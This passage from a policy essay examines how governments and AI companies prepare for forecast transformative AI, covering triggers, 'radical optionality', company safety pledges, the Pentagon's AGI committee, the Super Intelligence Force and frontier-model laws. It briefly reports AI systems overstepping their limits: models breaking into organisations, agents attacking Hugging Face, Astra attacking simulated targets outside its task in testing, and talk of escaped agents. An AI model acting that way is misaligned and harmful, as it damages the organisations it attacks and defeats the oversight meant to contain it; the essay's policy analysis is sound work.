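The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%. Coordination seems to help nearly everywhere without usually being enough to stop a crisis. If these rankings hold, governments could start building both abilities before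 agreeing which risks matter most.

These numbers deserve little weight. The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, relied on its own judgement instead of a panel of experts, and presents the results as a demonstration. The method also doesn't include triggers, so a government can use it to decide what to have ready but not when to start paying for it. Still, even weak evidence may be enough to justify one of the first steps the team recommends, naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, because it would cost so little.

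The paper's criticism of existing practice is more substantial. Britain ranks dangers in its National Security Risk Assessment, the secret analysis behind the public risk register. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Two years is too short for preparations that take much longer to complete. The canal country's tax reform takes eight years, so if the country waited until the loss of the ships was two years away, it would start six years too late.

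The paper's sources for the two-year limit date from 2018 and 2021, so officials may have changed the limit since. A risk that the assessment excludes may also still get attention elsewhere in government. Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, rather than a possible sudden emergency. But it also runs a separate National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues regard that assessment as the only current British route to preparing for an acute AI crisis.

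### Radical optionality and low regret

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a plan for governments to prepare without yet writing detailed rules. It is "radical" because governments would spend almost unlimited money and political capital on these preparations, even if a given measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, as long as it did not hold back innovation.

Their case against detailed rules is that governments predict technology badly and then can't easily change course. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Karnofsky similarly thinks governments have a much harder time than companies getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense, so he would rather governments keep their options open. He still wants them to hire people who understand the risks and to find out how advanced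 AI is in other countries.

China's one-child policy supports this argument, since the government kept it for well over a decade after fertility had fallen. It also suggests pairing any trigger with a condition for ending the measure. For example, if the canal country starts its income tax when traffic falls by a fifth, the law could end the tax if traffic recovers for five years.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a more cautious version. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose preparing for AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. They want every measure to pass five tests:

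1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
4. It doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

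The third test differs from Winter and Bullock's approach. A $50 billion testing centre that turned out to be unnecessary would fail this test, but could be acceptable under radical optionality. In the canal example, training tax inspectors is a low-regret measure, while sharply cutting the tolls is not.

Fist and colleagues also want the government to specify thresholds at which automated research would probably pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing research this way would do more good than harm, but preparing for it passes their tests because the decision on whether to do it comes later.

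### Two promises put to the test in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals.

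The change is reasonable in one respect, since if one company stops and the others carry on, the main result may be that a less careful company takes the lead. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. A company gives up almost nothing by pledging to pause while the trigger is far off, but it may lose its position by keeping the pledge once the trigger is near. It therefore has the most reason to withdraw the pledge just when others begin to rely on it. Anthropic did not need the agreement of anyone outside the company to withdraw its pledge.

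Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge, it paused its riskier training environments in August after its models had broken into three organisations. The written promise was a poor guide to when the company would stop and when it would continue.

OpenAI kept its threshold and applied it. On 1 September 2026, it said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cyber security. It began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

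This trigger had some effect. OpenAI announced that its own product was dangerous and limited what most customers could do with it. It may have helped that OpenAI could still sell the model under these limits. However, OpenAI had written the threshold, and it also decided that restricted access was a sufficient response. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already planning in August to change its rules. If a company revises its rules at about the time it applies them, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a release meets the standard the company would have set a year earlier.

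Anthropic removed the promised measure before it was due, while OpenAI kept its promise but decided how much the promise required. Two cases can't show how often companies will do either, but they suggest that a commitment is mainly useful as information if the company can rewrite it. Employees can use it to learn what to test for, and outsiders can use it to notice a retreat, as journalists did in February. A commitment that becomes hard to keep will bind a company only if someone else controls the text.

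Writing a trigger into law would make it harder to abandon. But Karnofsky's argument applies here too, because the difficulty of repealing a law would also make a badly chosen trigger harder to correct. As a compromise, a regulator could be allowed to tighten a trigger immediately but loosen it only after a year's notice and with published reasons, so that a company about to reach the trigger couldn't get it loosened in time.

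### When triggers fail

Some events give no sign beforehand. Fist and colleagues think automated research could speed up AI progress with little warning, and Mengesha and colleagues note that new capabilities can appear abruptly. In such cases, only measures already in force will help. Similarly, if the ships leave without any dredging, only immediate reform protects the canal country.

A signal may also be present without anyone being able to measure it. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. A spending threshold, even if measured accurately, would have missed the capability that legislators cared about. Companies base their own thresholds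 on capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues report that these differ so much that nobody can reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. Countries that disagree about where a danger begins may also fail to act together, as has happened in climate negotiations.

Even a clear signal can come too late. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber security, the level below Critical, in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The Critical level followed about seven months later. A government that waited for the first announcement to start recruiting experts and setting up secure testing, which Winter and Bullock expect to take years, would have had very little ready by the second. Triggers for AI therefore have to set off measures that already exist, such as a legal power that officials have rehearsed using, while slow work such as recruitment has to start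 without a trigger.

Finally, people may change the trigger instead of acting on it. 72news.ru reports that operators expect to close the Thames Barrier 50 times a year by 2035. Closures would then reach the threshold for raising the upstream defences fifteen years before the 2050 deadline. The agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, and e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* quotes an estimate that this and better forecasting could keep closures below 50 a year.

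That would be a legitimate way to stay under the limit, because fewer closures leave more time for maintenance, which the limit exists to protect. If the agency instead declared 70 closures acceptable without improving maintenance, it would postpone the work and leave London in greater danger. The same test applies to AI. A company that makes its model refuse dangerous requests may have reduced the risk, if users can't get round the refusals. If it instead raises its threshold for what counts as "dangerous" as the model improves, it becomes less likely to have to act but hasn't reduced the risk.

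### Can keeping options open become an excuse?

Critics of this approach fear that governments will keep preparing and never act. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, one critic says that London is planning too slowly for extreme weather and that investing now would save money later. In the canal country, each year of delay carries a risk of only about 0.7%, so a minister can always argue that next year's study will be better and that waiting one more year adds little risk. Over fifteen years, those delays add up to the full 10%.

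Radical optionality is open to this objection. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. But officials who disagree about what counts as "imminent" could honestly conclude each year that the time has not come. The thresholds that Fist and colleagues want would make the condition more precise, although a government could still respond to a crossed threshold with further study.

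Winter and Bullock have two replies. First, a government that has built no capacity won't act any sooner, and when it does act, it will do so in a panic and probably badly. Second, stricter measures, such as a treaty against advanced AI development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them lose nothing by supporting preparation in the meantime. The first reply is convincing. The second holds only if preparation doesn't use up the attention that stricter measures would need, and legislators who have just passed a reporting law may well feel that they have dealt with AI.

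Giving the option an expiry date protects better against endless delay. The Thames plan has a 2040 deadline for choosing a long-term option, and the agency moved its deadline closer when the evidence worsened. The canal parliament could go further and legislate for the income tax to begin in ten years, even if nobody had seen a dredger, unless a majority voted to postpone it. Ministers who wanted to wait would then have to argue publicly for a delay, and vote for it, each time the date came round.

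## What governments have done about forecasts of transformative AI

The canal government could act on its forecast by commissioning a study, building capacity, passing a rule with a trigger, reorganising agencies, or trying to prevent the event. By the start of December 2026, governments had commissioned some studies of advanced AI, built some capacity and passed some rules with triggers, but they had done very little to reorganise agencies or prevent transformative AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Congress has ordered the armed forces to plan for a technology that does not exist yet.

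### A Pentagon committee on AGI

In December 2025 Congress enacted its annual defence authorisation act, which required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), calls for a policy on AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act doesn't define AGI, but an earlier version, quoted in Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

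The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officer of each service, four under secretaries and the department's chief digital and AI officer. Their main tasks are to:

- forecast how AI might develop towards AGI, over several time horizons
- assess what adversaries might do with advanced AI, and find ways to defend against it
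- work out how advanced AI would affect military commanders
- write a strategy for adopting and controlling it, including ways for people to override it, the staff and money it would require, and measurable goals.

The committee must meet at least every three months. Its report is due to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

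Forecasts seem to have been the main reason for this measure. A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2025, a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, already proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with the same April deadline. Senator Jim Banks explained the reasoning in a March 2026 letter to the defence secretary, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Many experts predicted that AI might soon match people at various tasks, including AI research. Since nobody knew how fast this would happen, he thought it wise to prepare for several possibilities. But he also recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community in 2025, and that event had probably made the forecasts more persuasive.

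It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The act doesn't require the department to announce the committee or its meetings, so its silence is only weak evidence of delay. If the committee met every three months, starting in July instead of April would reduce the number of meetings before its report was due from four to three.

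The committee's lack of resources may be a bigger problem. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and its members already have demanding jobs. Basumallik and colleagues fear that the members will pass the work to junior officials, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the difficult disagreements for later. Banks asked for a briefing within 60 days, and regular requests like his may be the best way to keep the committee working.

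### Seven empty posts

An older Pentagon office provides better evidence of how long such an office takes to build. In 2022 the department assigned it to oversee the responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes a report by government auditors, who found that the office had filled three of the ten posts for this work by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the department share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

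After the department moved the office under its research chief, officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. Reorganising an agency can delay the hiring that makes it useful. The move into the Department of Homeland Security similarly weakened FEMA.

Hiring ten people may not have to take the four years in the auditors' figures, because officials said other work had come first, such as writing guidance on generative AI. But a government preparing for a forecast event will usually also have more urgent work, so estimates of how long it takes to build capacity are probably too short if they assume everyone's full attention.

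The defence act's timetable is also slow for this technology. Section 1533 gives another Pentagon team until June 2027 to agree a standard way of assessing AI models, and the department until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A presidential memorandum in June 2026, by contrast, gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer.

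Britain built its testing capacity earlier, founding the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, before any serious accident with a frontier model. In September 2026 the institute reported on tests of OpenAI's Astra it had run before the model's release. With its cyber safeguards switched off, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A government that began recruiting after the July attack would have struggled to run such a test by September.

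The United States tried to get similar access through an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse on AI and cyber security, according to AGORA's summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and Sanger and Volz note that it exempts open-source models. Thirty days may be enough for existing staff to test a model, but not for the government to hire new testers.

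### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of the companies' models, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows.

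Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vice President Vance and defence secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

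The Force's powers look small. Industry remains primarily responsible for managing risks under its charter, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new legal authority. The material released when Trump announced the Force gave it no role in enforcing the accord. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the new post would involve setting safety standards or reviewing models.

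The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its report, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, explains. The period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's deadline, although the charter allows an extension. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk:

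1. cyber security and critical infrastructure
2. biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
3. the control of AI models and accountability for them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs that council, dismissed a researcher's warnings in September as a media operation. The council may still reach alarming conclusions, but if its report is reassuring, critics will find it easy to reject. Michael is likely to have more practical influence. He belongs to the Force and, by law, to the Pentagon committee, and his organisation now includes the oversight office with seven vacancies.

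For now, the Force is mainly conducting a study, with some coordination. It has taken no staff or budget from any agency, so it is much more like the review President Bush requested in May 2001 than the Department of Homeland Security, which he created after the September 11 attacks. Events probably determined its timing, since Trump announced the plan in September amid calls for safeguards that had grown after the summer's incidents. But its purpose depends on a forecast, since Trump said in his announcement that he wanted America to lead in a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution".

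### Rules for the largest models

The European Union and some American states have passed binding rules for models above a certain size. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they made them. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model must normally also test it for serious risks, try to reduce them and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

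These thresholds mostly trigger testing and disclosure, and none of the three laws requires a developer to stop at a stated level of capability. The thresholds could also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train, as a spending threshold would have missed DeepSeek's model. Their main value may be the information they provide, because a regulator who receives safety plans and incident reports now will be better able to write a stricter rule later.

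In July 2026 the EU postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but legislators had agreed to it before the attack. It did not repeal the rules for general-purpose models, so it is poor evidence that the EU had stopped believing forecasts of more powerful AI.

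Britain can test models but has no comparable law. Its government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, yet its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

### A new Congress and its committees

In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

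The poll doesn't show that voters rewarded preparation for transformative AI, because it combined AI with data centres. Many people dislike data centres, and those angry about one nearby are reacting to something that already exists. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger rules, ranks AI as only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. As with floods, people tell pollsters that they support prevention, but the election provides little evidence that they will reward a politician for it.

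The new majority will still find it hard to pass a strong law. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore suggests adding AI measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill, which is how Congress passed section 1535.

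Some Democrats want to begin with a select panel to coordinate AI policy, because no existing committee covers AI's effects on jobs, security and technology companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule one out. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. Committee chairs kept their power over homeland security even after the 2001 attacks, so their successors may well resist giving up power over AI policy.

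Other work in Congress is further along. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents as they happen and advise colleagues on how to respond. Representative Lori Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the bill passed, this rule would be in place before such research became fully automatic.

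### Reorganising and delaying

No government has yet rebuilt a civilian department because AGI is forecast. The closest thing to a large reorganisation is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a military body that Hegseth proposed on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan. Armies already use autonomous weapons, so the proposal is largely a response to existing technology.

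Governments have done even less to prevent or delay transformative AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to pause advanced development, but Wiblin doesn't see a large enough majority in Congress to override a veto of such strong rules. American controls on chip exports slow development in China but aren't meant to slow it in the United States. The government has both loosened and tightened these controls. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. By then, a suspected espionage scandal involving Nvidia had increased the pressure for stricter controls.

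After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country may build.

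### Did governments move only after events?

The table lists the main measures by date, with the attack on Hugging Face in the middle. The reasons in the last column are judgements, since governments seldom give a single reason.

| Date | Measure | Kind of action | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain founds its AI Safety Institute | Capacity | Forecasts, after ChatGPT's success |
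| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Rule | Forecasts, after ChatGPT's success |
| December 2025 | Section 1535 becomes law | Study | Forecasts of AGI, and rivalry with China |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Rule | Forecasts of catastrophic harm |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on early access to models | Capacity | Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks |
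| **11–13 July 2026** | **AI agents attack Hugging Face** | | |
| 25 September 2026 | US announces an incident channel and dialogue with China | Talks | A planned summit, and perhaps the incidents |
| 29 September 2026 | Companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promises | Calls for safeguards after the incidents |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Study | Calls for safeguards after the incidents |
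| November 2026 | House members form a safety caucus | Capacity | Incidents and the election |

The claim that governments act only after events is wrong if an "event" means a serious accident. The first five measures all came before the attack, and section 1535 explicitly concerns systems that nobody has built. Counting the release of ChatGPT as an event could make the claim true, but it would also make almost any government measure on AI a response to an event, because an impressive new model has come out every few months.

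The table leaves out proposals that failed, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Some of these might have passed if an accident had happened first. The dates of successful measures therefore show that governments can act on AI forecasts, but not how often they refuse to.

The measures after July are not noticeably stronger than those before it. The incidents led to a voluntary accord and another study, while the most binding rules in the table predate them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House also worked with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders cannot judge whether those measures go further without knowing the details.

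It may be too early to see the full effect of the July attack. Congress took more than fourteen months after the attacks of 2001 to create the Department of Homeland Security, and the new majority does not take office until January. The July attack also did far less visible harm than the 2001 attacks. Wiblin thinks that the July attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but guesses that winning over Trump, or enough legislators to override him, would take something at least as shocking. He advises drafting good laws now, because after a worse incident the public may be furious and most of the legislators involved will know little about AI.

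### Too late, or right to hold back?

Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that with exponential progress "there are only two ways to respond: too early or too late", and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. His view is supported by the staffing figures, the late deadlines, and the American decision to ask for two studies of AI's risks years after other governments had begun testing models.

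Disbelief doesn't fully explain the delay. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey in which dozens of current and former American officials put the chance that people will lose control of AI at 10% or more, though that count can't show how common their view is. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cyber security agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials also held back because they were afraid of getting ahead of the president. He said he had seen technology executives telephone Trump to complain about a possible policy, which was then changed or dropped.

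Sanger and Volz also contrast the response to AI with the "1 percent doctrine" that Vice President Dick Cheney developed after September 2001, under which even a remote chance of catastrophe required action. The doctrine is a bad guide to AI policy because, unlike the cost-loss rule, it does not account for whether a measure would work.

Defenders of regulatory restraint have a reasonable case. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, the effects of most proposed rules are unknown, and governments are slow to reverse mistakes, as China was in ending its one-child policy. Trump argues that existing criminal and civil courts can deal with harmful uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the cyber security industry had stirred up the latest fears. If they are right, a pause would give up large benefits to prevent a danger that might be decades away or never come.

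However, the administration is doing more than waiting for better forecasts. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". That makes sense only if being first in AI will matter enormously, which is itself a forecast, and no better tested than the forecasts of disaster. Someone who thought the future of AI was too uncertain to act on would have no more reason to hurry than to pause.

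Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid expensive or irreversible measures, and it may be reason enough to reject a pause on present evidence, but it is a weak reason to leave the seven vacancies at the Pentagon unfilled. If each post cost $200,000 a year, filling them all would cost $1.4 million a year. Suppose the extra staff would prevent a mistake with a military AI system that would cost $100 million. Under the cost-loss rule, hiring them is worthwhile if the chance of that mistake is above 1.4% a year, regardless of when or whether AGI arrives.
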